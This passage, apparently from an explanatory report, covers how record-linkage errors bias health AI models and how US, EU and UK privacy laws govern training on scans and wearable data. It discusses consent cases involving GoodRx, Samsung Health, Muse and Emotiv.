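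A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score. The units are bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. Suppose a scan customer and a hospital patient have the same birth date, postcode and sex:

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/25,000 | 24,250 | 14.57 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 1,800 | 10.81 |
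| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Total | | | | 26.37 |

Sex adds very little, because half of all strangers would agree on it too.

The score has to overcome a low starting probability. If the hospital file has one million candidate records and exactly one belongs to the customer, the odds that any particular record is hers are about one to a million, or −19.93 bits. Adding the two figures gives

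26.37 − 19.93 = 6.44 bits,

which means odds of about 86 to 1, or a match probability of about 99%.

If the customer has moved house and her postcode no longer matches, the match probability falls from 99% to about 0.5%, because a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is −3.32 bits for the postcode. The company would then need more details, such as her name, to find her.

The calculation assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that for two different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Twin sisters who live together are the clearest exception. They share a birth date, postcode and sex, so the method would give each sister's record a score of 99% for the same scan. Students in a hall of residence are a milder exception, since they share a postcode and are mostly of similar age.

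### How linkage errors bias a model

With these figures, all three fields agree for only 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 86% of true matches. A company that required all three to agree would miss the other 14%, and it could not safely assume those customers were healthy.

False links can do even more damage when the other file contains only sick people. Suppose the company compares its 100,000 customers with a register of 50,000 people who have the cancer from the earlier example, which 13 of the customers develop within a year. The chance that two strangers agree on all three fields is 1/25,000 × 0.0005 × 0.5, or one in 100 million. With five billion pairs to compare, about 50 customers would match a stranger on the register, while only about 11 of the 13 real cases would match their own entries. More than four-fifths of the scans labelled as cancer would therefore come from people without the disease,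 although the same three fields gave a match probability of 99% in the hospital file. A match with the register is much more likely to be a coincidence because almost none of the customers are on it.

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm to paediatric intensive care records*, a 2015 study by Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, measured errors like these in English hospital data. The researchers tested the method that links a patient's hospital visits, using 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care for which a separate register showed which admissions belonged to the same child. The method wrongly joined only 0.2% of the admissions that it should have kept apart, but it missed 4.1% of the true links and so underestimated readmissions by almost 4%.

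Even an error of 4% can matter when it affects some groups more than others, as it often does. The same team studied hospital admissions in general in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors in hospital administrative data* (2017). The share of missed links fell from 8.6% in 1998 to 0.4% in 2015. Missed links were more common among ethnic minorities, people in poor areas, foreign patients and people with no fixed address, and these errors biased the readmission rates of several groups. Adding a step that scored the probability of a match, much as Fellegi and Sunter proposed, reduced the bias for nearly all of these groups.

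A model trained on such data would learn the bias as if it were a fact about health. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups develop a disease, but the company misses one in five links for the second group. Its data will show a rate of 8% for the second group, and the model will tend to underestimate that group's risk. Testing the model on other customers from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because the test labels have the same gap.

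A company can look for signs of bias by comparing the customers it linked to medical records with those it couldn't link. If the unlinked customers are much poorer or more often from ethnic minorities, the labels are probably biased. Checking individual links is harder, especially for a developer who gets the data through a broker, because the file no longer contains the names and addresses that would reveal a false match.

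## Which privacy laws apply when no clinic is involved

In the United States, the privacy law that applies to a medical image depends mostly on who holds it. HIPAA covers an ultrasound image of a liver on a hospital's computer, but usually not a copy on a spa's server or a customer's phone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, and a handful of states regulate those copies. The European Union and the United Kingdom each base their rules on the data instead, so one law covers all three copies.

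### Who HIPAA covers

HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. US federal regulations define a covered entity as a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts billing data between formats, or a health care provider that sends health information electronically as part of a standard transaction (eCFR, *§ 160.103 Definitions*). Nearly all standard transactions are dealings with insurers, such as claiming payment or checking a patient's eligibility. HHS, the federal health department, says an organisation outside these definitions "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules".

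A spa that measures customers' fat and muscle, takes card payments at the door and never deals with an insurer is outside HIPAA, because it makes no standard transactions. This is true even if the spa counts as a health care provider, which it plausibly could. Under the regulation, health care includes an assessment of someone's physical condition, and a provider is anyone who provides such care, or gets paid for it, in the normal course of business. Emailing a customer her results doesn't bring the spa under HIPAA, because the email has nothing to do with insurance.

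HIPAA doesn't cover Neko's American clinics for the same reason, since they don't take part in any insurance plans either. Customers can pay for the $499 scan from the tax-free accounts that Americans use for medical bills, which must make it feel even more like ordinary medicine. Neko Health's *Clinic Privacy Notice* also has sections on "Treatment", "Payment" and "Health Care Operations", the three uses that HIPAA allows without a patient's authorisation, so even a customer who knows a little about HIPAA could think it applies.

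The practice would lose this exemption as soon as it began sending electronic claims to insurers itself. It would become a covered entity, and HIPAA would protect the identifiable records of all its patients, including those who paid out of pocket.

A business associate is an outside company that handles identifiable patient data on a covered entity's behalf. *Are You a Covered Entity?*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives examples such as a freelance transcriptionist who types up a doctor's notes. A written contract between the two sides must set out what the associate will do. If a hospital hired Midjourney to scan its patients, Midjourney would probably be a business associate for those scans, but HIPAA would still not cover identical scans from its spa. The company would have to store the two sets of scans separately, or at least track where each scan came from.

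### When a patient sends hospital records to an app

HIPAA also stops applying to the app's copy when a patient tells a hospital to send her records to an app that works for neither the hospital nor an insurer, according to HHS guidance on health apps. The hospital's copy stays protected. If she connects her hospital account to ChatGPT, for example, different rules apply to the hospital's copy of a blood test result and to ChatGPT's copy.

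HIPAA, like the information-blocking rules, generally stops the hospital from refusing to send records to an app because it distrusts the app, even if the app will share the records for research or does not encrypt the data it stores. The hospital is not liable under HIPAA for what the app later does. A 2020 ruling, *Ciox Health v. Azar*, limited the right to send records to a third party to electronic copies of electronic health records, but those are the copies an app would use anyway.

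However, HIPAA does apply to the data in an app if the hospital itself supplies the app, or another company supplies it on the hospital's behalf, because the developer is then a business associate. This is true even if the app looks identical on a phone to one that HIPAA doesn't cover.

A good argument for this arrangement is that the records are about the patient, and a hospital that could veto apps could stop her from taking her history to a competitor. But she may not realise that when she taps "allow", the records sent to the app lose HIPAA protection. In its guidance, HHS suggests that hospitals consider warning patients about the risks of an insecure transfer, but it does not require them to warn patients about the loss of HIPAA protection.

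### The FTC Act

HHS directs developers of health apps to six sets of federal rules that might apply to them. Of these, only HIPAA is a general privacy law for health data. The broadest is the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

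Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness, so a company's own promises carry a lot of legal weight. Midjourney has written that customers can ask for the deletion of their scans at any time. If it opened the spa on those terms and then kept scans that customers had asked it to delete, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. A competitor that kept scans but had promised nothing would be harder to pursue and might go unpunished, because the FTC would have to show that keeping them caused substantial harm.

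The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first violation of the Act alone. It can seek a fine if the company has broken a specific FTC rule, and one such rule covers health apps.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

In 2009, Congress ordered the FTC to write the Health Breach Notification Rule for online health records that HIPAA did not cover. If someone acquires a customer's identifiable health data without her authorisation, the company that held the data must tell her within 60 days. It must also tell the FTC and, if the breach affects at least 500 people in one state, the local media. The rule applies only to "unsecured" data, which mainly means data without adequate encryption.

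The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* was written in 2009, before most health apps existed, and the version amended in 2024 explains how it applies to them. The rule covers any "personal health record", meaning an electronic record of someone's identifiable health information that is mainly for that person's own use and has the technical capacity to draw information from more than one source.

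In the FTC's examples, the rule does not cover a website that only gives information about diseases, because the site keeps no record of the visitor. If visitors can log in and enter their symptoms, the site holds a health record, but the record has only one source. Once the site also collects their location, the record has two sources and the rule applies. The second source needn't contain health information, and customers needn't use it. A diet app that can read the phone's calendar is covered even if no customer connects a calendar.

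The rule would probably cover a scan company that gave customers an account combining their scans with readings from a watch. It would be much harder to apply to a company that only gave customers printed reports, because those customers would have no electronic record to use.

The amendments also settled that a company's own decision to hand over data counts as a breach if the customer did not authorise it, even when no hacker is involved. Several industry groups objected that Congress had meant something narrower and that the FTC was turning a duty to report breaches into a general consent law. The FTC replied that the 2009 statute refers to authorisation by the individual, not by the company holding the data. The FTC seems to have the stronger argument on the wording.

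### GoodRx

The FTC had already used this reading in 2023, in its first case under the rule, against GoodRx. The company offers online medical appointments and discounts on prescription drugs, and more than 55 million people had visited or used its website or apps since January 2017. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised never to share health information with advertisers, and had then given Facebook, Google and others the names of users' medicines and details of their conditions.

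In August 2019, GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including heart and blood pressure medicines. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook so that it could find their profiles and show them health-related adverts. A seal on the page for its online appointments suggested that GoodRx complied with HIPAA, which the FTC said was false.

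The FTC charged GoodRx with deception for breaking its promises, and with violating the breach rule by not telling users about the sharing. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, or less than three cents for each of those 55 million people. The other terms probably mattered more. They banned GoodRx from sharing health data for advertising, required users' express consent before most other sharing, and made GoodRx tell the recipients to delete what they had received. A second case that year, against the maker of the ovulation app Premom, ended with a $100,000 penalty. Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether a company's own sharing counts as a "breach".

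GoodRx had also let the recipients use the data for their own research and development, which is what an AI developer would want. In its 2024 amendments, the FTC gives the example of a medication app that breaks its privacy promises by giving health data to companies that use it for their own purposes, including improving their products. The app may still use contractors for storage or payments if it clearly discloses this and their contracts forbid any other use of the data.

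The FTC's breach rule probably wouldn't apply if Midjourney trained a tumour detector in-house on its own customers' scans, because nobody new would have acquired the scans. Giving them to another AI company without authorisation probably would be a breach. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked the FTC to extend the definition of a breach to a company that collects data for one purpose and later uses them for another, undisclosed one, but the FTC adopted its proposed definition without change.

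It is also less certain now how actively the FTC will enforce any of this. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reported that the agency had rescinded a measure on health apps, calling it a rule in the headline and a policy in the summary. The measure was most likely the September 2021 policy statement that first announced the broad reading. The FTC can withdraw a policy statement on its own, but it normally has to consult the public before repealing a regulation. If it rescinded only the statement, the 2024 amendments still bind health apps, though the withdrawal suggests that the FTC may be reluctant to bring another case like GoodRx.

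### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State has gone much further than the federal government. The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) requires a company to have a reason to collect health data, whether or not it has promised anything.

The Act protects personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. Its examples include vital signs, bodily functions, diagnoses and genetic data, as well as health information that a company infers from other facts, by machine learning or any other means.

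According to *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington attorney general's office, an app that tracks someone's digestion collects health data, but buying toilet paper does not create any. If a shop uses purchases of ordinary goods to give a customer a "pregnancy prediction score", that score is also health data. By this standard, a 3D map of someone's fat and muscle almost certainly counts.

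The Act applies to companies of any size that do business in Washington or aim their products at people there. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose data a company collects in the state. It would cover a tourist scanned in Seattle. It might also cover a Seattle resident who flew to San Francisco for a scan, because Midjourney already sells image software across the United States and could have trouble arguing that it does no business in Washington.

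A company may collect health data without consent only as far as necessary to provide something the customer has asked for. For any other purpose, it needs her consent to that specific purpose, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. "Collect" here includes inferring, deriving and otherwise processing data, so training a model on scans a company already has counts as collecting data.

Suppose again that a woman buys a scan to see whether she has gained muscle. The company needs the scan to produce her report, so it can make the scan without a separate consent form. It doesn't need to train a tumour detector for her muscle report, so it would need consent for that. Using her scan to improve the software that measures muscle is less clear-cut. The company could call this part of the service, but would have difficulty defending it as "necessary" because it could produce her report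 without using her scan this way.

A company that has consent to collect a scan needs separate consent to share it with another company, even a sister company under the same brand. It doesn't need this second consent to share the scan with a contractor that only helps provide the service, in line with the purpose the customer was told about. Before the company can sell scans, each customer must sign a document that names the buyer and the purpose. The document expires after a year, and the company can't make signing it a condition of getting a scan. De-identified data fall outside the Act, so whether these rules apply depends on the standard for removing identity.

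The Act exempts some research, but the exemption would not suit most product development. The research must be "public or peer-reviewed", in the public interest, and under the continuing supervision of an ethics board or similar body that has checked the privacy safeguards. A separate exemption covers research under the federal rules on human subjects. A company that trained a private model and published nothing would struggle to use the first exemption, and could use the second only if it had run the project under those rules.

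The My Health My Data Act also exempts information protected by HIPAA and health care information governed by Washington's older medical records law. A cash-only clinic in Seattle might therefore be subject to neither HIPAA nor the My Health My Data Act, but it would still have to follow the medical records law. A spa without clinicians would probably have to follow all of the newer Act.

Customers can sue under the Act as well as complain to the attorney general. The right to sue comes from the state's general consumer protection law, which requires a private plaintiff to show an injury to her "business or property". That could be a serious obstacle for someone whose only complaint is that her scan helped to train a model, because she has lost no money and distress is not enough. She might argue that she would have paid less for the scan had she known about the training.

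Samsung's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Statement* (2025) is an example of how a wearable maker responds to laws like this one. The company lists vital signs, menstrual cycles, medical records that users store in its app, and health information derived through machine learning. It offers users rights to see and delete the data, and promises to ask for consent "where required by applicable law". Samsung mostly refers readers to its other privacy notices for the reasons it collects the data. A user could not find out from the statement alone whether her heart rate would be used to train a model.

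### Other states, and two bills

Nevada also passed a consumer health data law in 2023. Like Washington's, it requires companies to get consent before collecting more data than a requested service needs, and separate consent before sharing data. But the law covers data only if the company uses them to identify someone's health status. A company that had used an abdominal scan only to measure fat could argue that the scan was not yet health data about the liver. Customers cannot sue under Nevada's law, so enforcement depends on the state.

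California law matters most for the planned spa in San Francisco, and the state has no close equivalent of Washington's Act. Its medical confidentiality law covers licensed providers whether or not they bill insurers, so it applies to a cash-only clinic even though HIPAA does not. The same law treats some companies that offer health software or devices as providers, though it is not clear that a machine for measuring fat and muscle would bring a spa into that group. California's general privacy law, which applies mainly to larger companies, classes health information as sensitive. It lets customers limit some uses of this data but generally does not require companies to ask first. Customers who take no action could therefore have less protection in California than in Washington.

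New York nearly enacted a stricter law than Washington's. Its legislature approved the New York Health Information Privacy Act in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. The bill would have made companies wait at least 24 hours after someone first used a service before asking them to authorise any use of their health data beyond a short list of permitted purposes. A spa, for example, could not have asked first-time customers for this authorisation at check-in.

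Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would extend protections similar to HIPAA's to health apps, wearables and other services that HIPAA doesn't cover. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version of it that the UK kept after Brexit cover personal data in general. A spa, a hospital and a watch maker can all be controllers under these laws, and refusing insurance does not exempt them.

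The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. Being European is not enough for it to apply, so a French tourist who bought a scan on impulse in San Francisco would probably not be covered. Midjourney would have to comply if it opened a spa in Paris.

Health data are a "special category" under Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans their use unless one of ten exceptions applies. A controller also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for any personal data. A company can sometimes justify using ordinary data because it has a legitimate interest or needs them to fulfil a contract, but neither reason is an Article 9 exception. A spa therefore can't justify training on scans simply because better software is good for its business.

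*Addressing Bias, Privacy, Security, and Patient Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Healthcare* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit consent as the typical basis for using health data under the GDPR. It is also the most straightforward basis for a scan company, because the customer clearly agrees to a particular use and can later withdraw. Consent would work for the scan itself and, if the company asked for that too, for training.

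Another exception covers preventive medicine, diagnosis and health care. The people handling the data must be health professionals or others with a duty of secrecy, so a clinic like Neko's could rely on this exception for the scan and the consultation, but a spa without clinicians probably couldn't. Even for the clinic, the exception would be a weak basis for training a commercial model, because it is about caring for patients and the model is meant for future customers.

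The research exception is the most likely to tempt a developer. Scientific research has a broad meaning under the GDPR and includes privately funded work. But the exception must rest on EU or national law, so its conditions vary by country, and the company must have safeguards, such as using no more data than the research needs. The UK Parliament made clear in 2025 that commercial research can count as scientific, but research that uses health data on this ground must also be in the public interest. A published study of early liver disease would have a decent case for meeting that test, but tuning an app to increase subscription renewals would not.

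In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a further exception for AI development, meant for sensitive data that end up in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A company that sets out to collect body scans would struggle to rely on this exception, because it collects the health data deliberately.

European courts have also taken a broad view of data that reveal someone's health only indirectly. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the details people enter when they order pharmacy medicines online are health data, even if no prescription is needed and the medicine may be for someone else. A guess about a person's health can therefore come under Article 9 even if it is wrong. An ordinary phone photograph is not normally health data, but an estimate of insulin resistance made from it with the help of software like Google's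 PhotoScan would be. The photographs used to train such software are harder to classify, but a developer that collects them to predict disease should probably assume that Article 9 applies from the start.

Two hospital cases described by Singh and colleagues show how the American and European approaches differ. In Project Nightingale, the American hospital group Ascension transferred more than 50 million patient records to Google without telling the patients. The companies relied on a business associate agreement, and HHS investigated but found no HIPAA violation. In London, the Royal Free hospital trust gave 1.6 million patient records to Google's DeepMind for an app that detects kidney injury, also without telling the patients. In 2017, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law but didn't fine it. The projects weren't identical, and the British ruling predates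 the GDPR, but the American case shows that patients may not be asked for consent even when HIPAA applies.

### Four organisations compared

The table covers organisations that want to train a model on identifiable scans or readings. The Washington column applies only if the organisation or its customers have the necessary connection with that state. The last column applies only if the organisation is subject to European or UK law.

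| Organisation | HIPAA | FTC rules | Washington's My Health My Data Act | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan spa with no clinicians | No | FTC Act applies; breach rule probably applies if customers get an app that can combine sources | Applies; training needs consent | Training needs explicit consent or the research exception |
| Cash-only scan clinic | No, unless it starts sending electronic insurance transactions | FTC Act applies; breach rule may apply to its app | Mostly exempt where the state's medical records law governs the data | Health care exception can cover the scan; training usually needs explicit consent or the research exception |
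| Hospital that bills insurers | Yes | Breach rule does not apply; FTC Act generally reaches only for-profit hospitals | Exempt for data that HIPAA protects | Health care exception covers treatment; training usually needs explicit consent or the research exception |
| Wearable maker | No, unless it handles data for a hospital or insurer | FTC Act applies; breach rule usually applies to its app | Applies; training needs consent | Training needs explicit consent or the research exception |

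## What valid consent requires and how companies ask for it

A scan spa in Paris that wanted to train a tumour detector on its customers' scans would probably have to ask for their consent. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For health data it must also be explicit, and customers must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. UK law has the same requirements. In most American states, the spa would only have to avoid misleading its customers or harming them unfairly.

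### The European tests

Consent is freely given if the customer has a real choice, which means she can refuse or withdraw "without detriment". A company will struggle to show this if it makes a service depend on consent to something the service doesn't need. The spa can measure muscle without training a tumour detector, so it would risk breaking the law if it turned away a customer who refused to let it use her data for training. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must be free to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without giving up the service. If necessary, the company may charge "an appropriate fee" for an equivalent version without those uses.

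The rules on discounts are less clear. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts that a company can offer some incentives if it can prove that people still had a free choice. A company could probably take €20 off a €400 scan for customers who agree to training, but it probably couldn't make the scan free for them and charge everyone else €400, because many people couldn't afford to refuse.

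Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and a company with several purposes needs consent for each (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*). "Improving our services" is too vague to cover training a tumour detector, because it could also mean repairing a sign-in page. For consent to be informed, the customer needs to know at least who wants her data, which data they want, how they will use it and that she can withdraw her consent. The company must explain this in plain language and keep it separate from its other terms.

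Unambiguous consent requires a clear act. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count as consent, so leaving on a training setting that is on by default doesn't count either. Neko's American clinics treat use of their services as consent to their privacy notice, which wouldn't be valid consent for health data in Europe.

Explicit consent also requires the customer to state her agreement. Someone who steps onto a scanner platform has clearly shown that she wants a scan, but she hasn't stated that she agrees to training. She could state this by ticking an empty box next to a sentence such as "I agree that the company may use my scans to train software that looks for tumours." If the spa added on the next line that the scan and its price stay the same whatever she chooses, it would have a good chance of passing the other tests for valid consent.

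If a customer agreed with one tap in an app, she shouldn't have to post a letter to withdraw. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of her data unlawful, but it doesn't settle what the company must do about a model it has already trained. The company must also be able to prove that she consented, so it needs a record of the request as she saw it.

### The weaker American baseline

American privacy law mostly relies on companies to publish what they do and on customers to protect themselves. Pistilli and Trevelin call this "privacy self-management", a term from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include the collection, use and sharing of brain data, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. But a company that accurately describes its training in a long policy has usually met the basic legal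 requirements, even if hardly anyone opens it.

Some states require more. Washington's My Health My Data Act defines consent almost as European law does and bars companies from obtaining it through deceptive design. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have laws that treat brain data as a separate category, according to the law firm Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). Colorado requires companies to get consent first, while California gives people a limited right to opt out, according to Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025). Unlike Colorado's law, California's protects employees.

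Colorado's rule may have a loophole, because it protects only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. A headband maker that trained a model on recordings without names could argue that it didn't intend to identify anyone and so didn't need to ask for consent.

### Agreeing to a service, to research and to training

A woman who buys a headband to track her sleep agrees to let it record her brain activity because it needs the recording to produce her sleep report. This is consent to a service, and consent to research usually involves more. She would learn who runs the study, what it is for, what the risks are and how to leave, and an ethics board would normally have checked the consent form first.

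Training a commercial model doesn't fit well into either category. She doesn't need the model for her sleep report, and the company may want more recordings without having a research question. To get her consent to training, the company has to ask about it specifically.

Companies often get around this by putting everything into one agreement. Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain activity, did so in its *Privacy Policy* of July 2025. A user who accepted the software licence also accepted that Emotiv could use her recordings "for scientific and historical research purposes and to improve the Services". Some Emotiv apps let users opt out of sharing, but Emotiv restricted the services it offered to those who did.

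In the same policy, Emotiv promised to tell participants in formal experiments the purpose of each one and to ask for their explicit consent every time. Someone who wore the headset every day for a year without joining an experiment would get only the licence. Emotiv justified the difference by saying that a recording without a name "does not and cannot identify you". If that were true, European law wouldn't require consent at all, but the claim is doubtful for brain recordings. If the recordings are personal health data, consent through the licence would probably be neither freely given nor specific enough to be valid.

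Companies can sell a similar product on other terms. NextSense, which makes earbuds that record brain activity, keeps data sharing off by default and promises not to use anyone's data without explicit consent, according to *How we keep your data safe* (Shure, 2025). That is the company's own description, but it at least gives customers a clear promise to hold the company to.

### Samsung Health's deletion warning

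In July 2026, some users of Samsung Health, the app that stores data from Samsung's watches and phones, found a new switch called "Consent to the Use of Health Data for AI Training and Modelling". According to Android Authority's *Samsung won't kill your health data if you don't consent* (2026), the data included sleep, steps, medicines, menstrual cycles and medical records with diagnoses and test results. Samsung wanted to use the data to improve its health algorithms and AI features, and said that people might review the data.

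Users who tried to turn the switch off saw a warning that they would no longer be able to sync health data with their Samsung account and that "your health data will be deleted unless retained pursuant to applicable law". 9to5Google's *Samsung Health won’t delete all of your data if you opt out* at first described this as a choice between allowing training and making the app nearly useless in the long term.

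Samsung then said that the warning was misleading, that the consent was optional, and that after a withdrawal "only the data collected for AI development will be deleted". Users could keep their existing records and continue using the app. The website SamMobile tested this and found that records stayed visible and kept syncing, according to TechRepublic's *Samsung Says Health AI Opt-Out Will Not Delete User Records* (2026). Samsung also said it was rewriting the notice.

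If the first wording had been accurate, the consent would almost certainly have failed Europe's requirement that consent be freely given. Samsung doesn't need to train a model to store and sync step counts, and losing years of health records is a detriment. The warning appeared only when users tried to leave, but that wouldn't have helped Samsung, because users must be free to withdraw consent as well as to refuse it.

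Samsung's app wrongly warned users that they would lose their records if they withdrew consent, which could have kept some of them from withdrawing. A user may have agreed freely on Monday, then changed her mind on Tuesday but pressed "cancel" to avoid losing five years of records. Samsung would find it very hard to prove that she still had a free choice on Tuesday, because its own app had told her otherwise. The mistake made no difference for people who never touched the switch again. For the others, the obvious remedy would be to show them the corrected notice and ask again.

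American law could also apply to this case, since the FTC could well consider a false warning deceptive if it stops people from leaving a training programme.

Even with the right wording, users didn't learn much about the human review. TechRepublic noted that Samsung hadn't explained whether reviewers see identifiable data, coded data or only group totals. Samsung also hadn't published a full list of the regions where the switch appeared, so the European tests may not have applied to all of these users. Even where they didn't apply, someone deciding whether to share their diagnoses would probably want to know whether a stranger could see them with their name.

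### Interaxon and the Muse headband

The Canadian company Interaxon sells a headband called Muse that records brain activity during sleep and meditation. In November 2026, *Science* magazine and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network reported that the company had trained a model on its customers' recordings without explicitly telling them. According to *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026), Interaxon removed names and email addresses from about 50,000 hours of recordings before training the model on them.

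Interaxon accepted the criticism, replying, "We agree users should be explicitly informed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*). It then changed its privacy policy to disclose that it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data.

The company had discussed the model publicly. In a June 2025 press release, Muse claimed more than a billion minutes of brain activity from over 16 million sessions and said that this data "underpins" its brain model. A billion minutes is nearly 17 million hours, so the 50,000 hours in the later reports would be about 0.3% of the collection. Both figures could be right if Interaxon trained on a small selection, but the press release gave the impression that the model used the whole collection. A customer who wanted to sleep better also had no reason to read an announcement written for investors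 and researchers.

Under the European tests, these customers couldn't have given informed consent to something they didn't know about. Interaxon would have needed another legal ground, such as the research exception, or a convincing argument that the recordings were anonymous. The answer under American law is less clear. Saying nothing can be deceptive if it leaves customers with a false impression about something important, and a policy that listed the uses of their data but left out AI training might do that. The FTC would still have a stronger case against a company like GoodRx, which broke an explicit promise.

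The new policy gives later customers some notice, but a company can't get consent under European law by editing a web page, because customers do nothing to agree. 許 (2026) reported in *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* that Emotiv had trained what it calls a Large Brain model on recordings from users of its high-end devices. After the investigation, Emotiv went further than giving notice and changed its terms so that it can train on de-identified brain data only if the user opts in.

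The investigators also checked the policies of 57 firms that record people's brain activity. Only six clearly ruled out selling the recordings, and over two-thirds allowed them to pass to a buyer if the company was sold. Eleven had privacy policies that covered only visitors to their websites, and four had no policy at all, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). Customers of these 15 firms, about a quarter of the total, therefore could not have found a policy on their brain recordings.

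Companies have good reasons to want this kind of data. 許 describes a seizure detector that the start-up Piramidal developed with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, using more than 4 million hours of recordings. It caught 90% of seizures in early research, though that figure is of little use without the number of false alarms. Tech Times UK noted that the investigation didn't establish that Interaxon's model can detect seizures. Even if it can, Interaxon could have asked its customers for consent first.

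### Prism's separate research copy

Prism Labs makes body-scanning software that other companies build into their fitness apps. The software estimates body fat and similar measurements from pictures users take of themselves. In some of these apps, Prism also asks users to let it keep some of their data for its own research. Under Prism's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2026), written for residents of Washington and Nevada, users can refuse and still get the same scan.

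When someone agrees, Prism copies part of her data and stores the copy separately from the data it uses for her scan. Samsung seems to do something similar, since it also distinguishes a user's records from the data it collects for AI development, but its first warning made the two sound the same. A company that keeps a separate copy can delete the research data without affecting the service, and can truthfully tell users so.

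Prism's request would do well on the requirement that consent be freely given. It would do less well on specificity, because the purposes include improving "Prism's technology" and developing benchmarks for healthier ranges. A user could reasonably take the first of these to include training a model, but Prism should state whether it does.

The weakest part of Prism's consent process is withdrawal, which is much harder than tapping "agree". Prism doesn't receive names or email addresses, which is good for privacy but makes it hard to find one person's pictures. A user who wants to withdraw has to email Prism, which then needs help from the company whose app she used. Even then, Prism warns that it "may not be feasible" to locate her data. Prism could reduce the problem by giving each user a random code in the app, which she could send back later to have the matching pictures deleted, though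 the code would also make her data easier to link to her.

### Whether people read the request

These tests depend on people reading what a company tells them, and most of the evidence suggests that they don't. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited.

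For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a social network that didn't exist. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this clause.

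Students joining a social network have little reason to be careful, and people might read more closely before sharing a body scan. But even in clinical trials, where staff often explain the form in person, many participants don't fully understand what they are agreeing to. Tam and colleagues (2015) combined three decades of studies and found that about 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, but only about half understood that their treatment was assigned at random.

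The design of a consent request can matter more than its content. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people different cookie notices. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Few people have strong views about cookies, so the effects might be smaller for medical records. Still, a company that wants more training data has an obvious reason to hide the option to refuse on a second page.

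### An experiment with heart patients

Granular consent lets users choose which data to share and with whom. For example, a user might let her cardiologist see her heart rate and sleep data, let university researchers see only her heart rate, and refuse everyone else. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) tested whether older heart patients would find such choices useful or just tiring.

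The research began with a 90-minute online workshop for five experts in digital health, ethics, data science and medical informatics. The experts wanted a consent screen to show how long an organisation keeps data, point out less obvious risks, and give something back to users, such as news of the study. They also wanted it to group the choices by purpose and adapt them to the situation, for example to who was asking.

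The team then built two versions of a phone consent form. The simple version listed all the recipients and purposes on one screen, and users couldn't choose which recipient got which data. The detailed version let them make those choices over several screens. Seven heart patients aged 55 to 74, who had all tracked their own health for more than a year, tried both versions. Some started with the simple version and others with the detailed one, so that the order wouldn't bias the results.

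The questionnaires showed no significant difference between the forms. Patients found both easy to use, with scores above 84 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and neither felt like much work. Their willingness to share data averaged 5 out of 7 with both forms. Their sense of control over their information averaged 5.62 out of 7 with the simple form and 4.86 with the detailed one, although one would expect the detailed form to score higher. But with seven people, only a very large difference would have shown up reliably, and this one could easily be due to chance.

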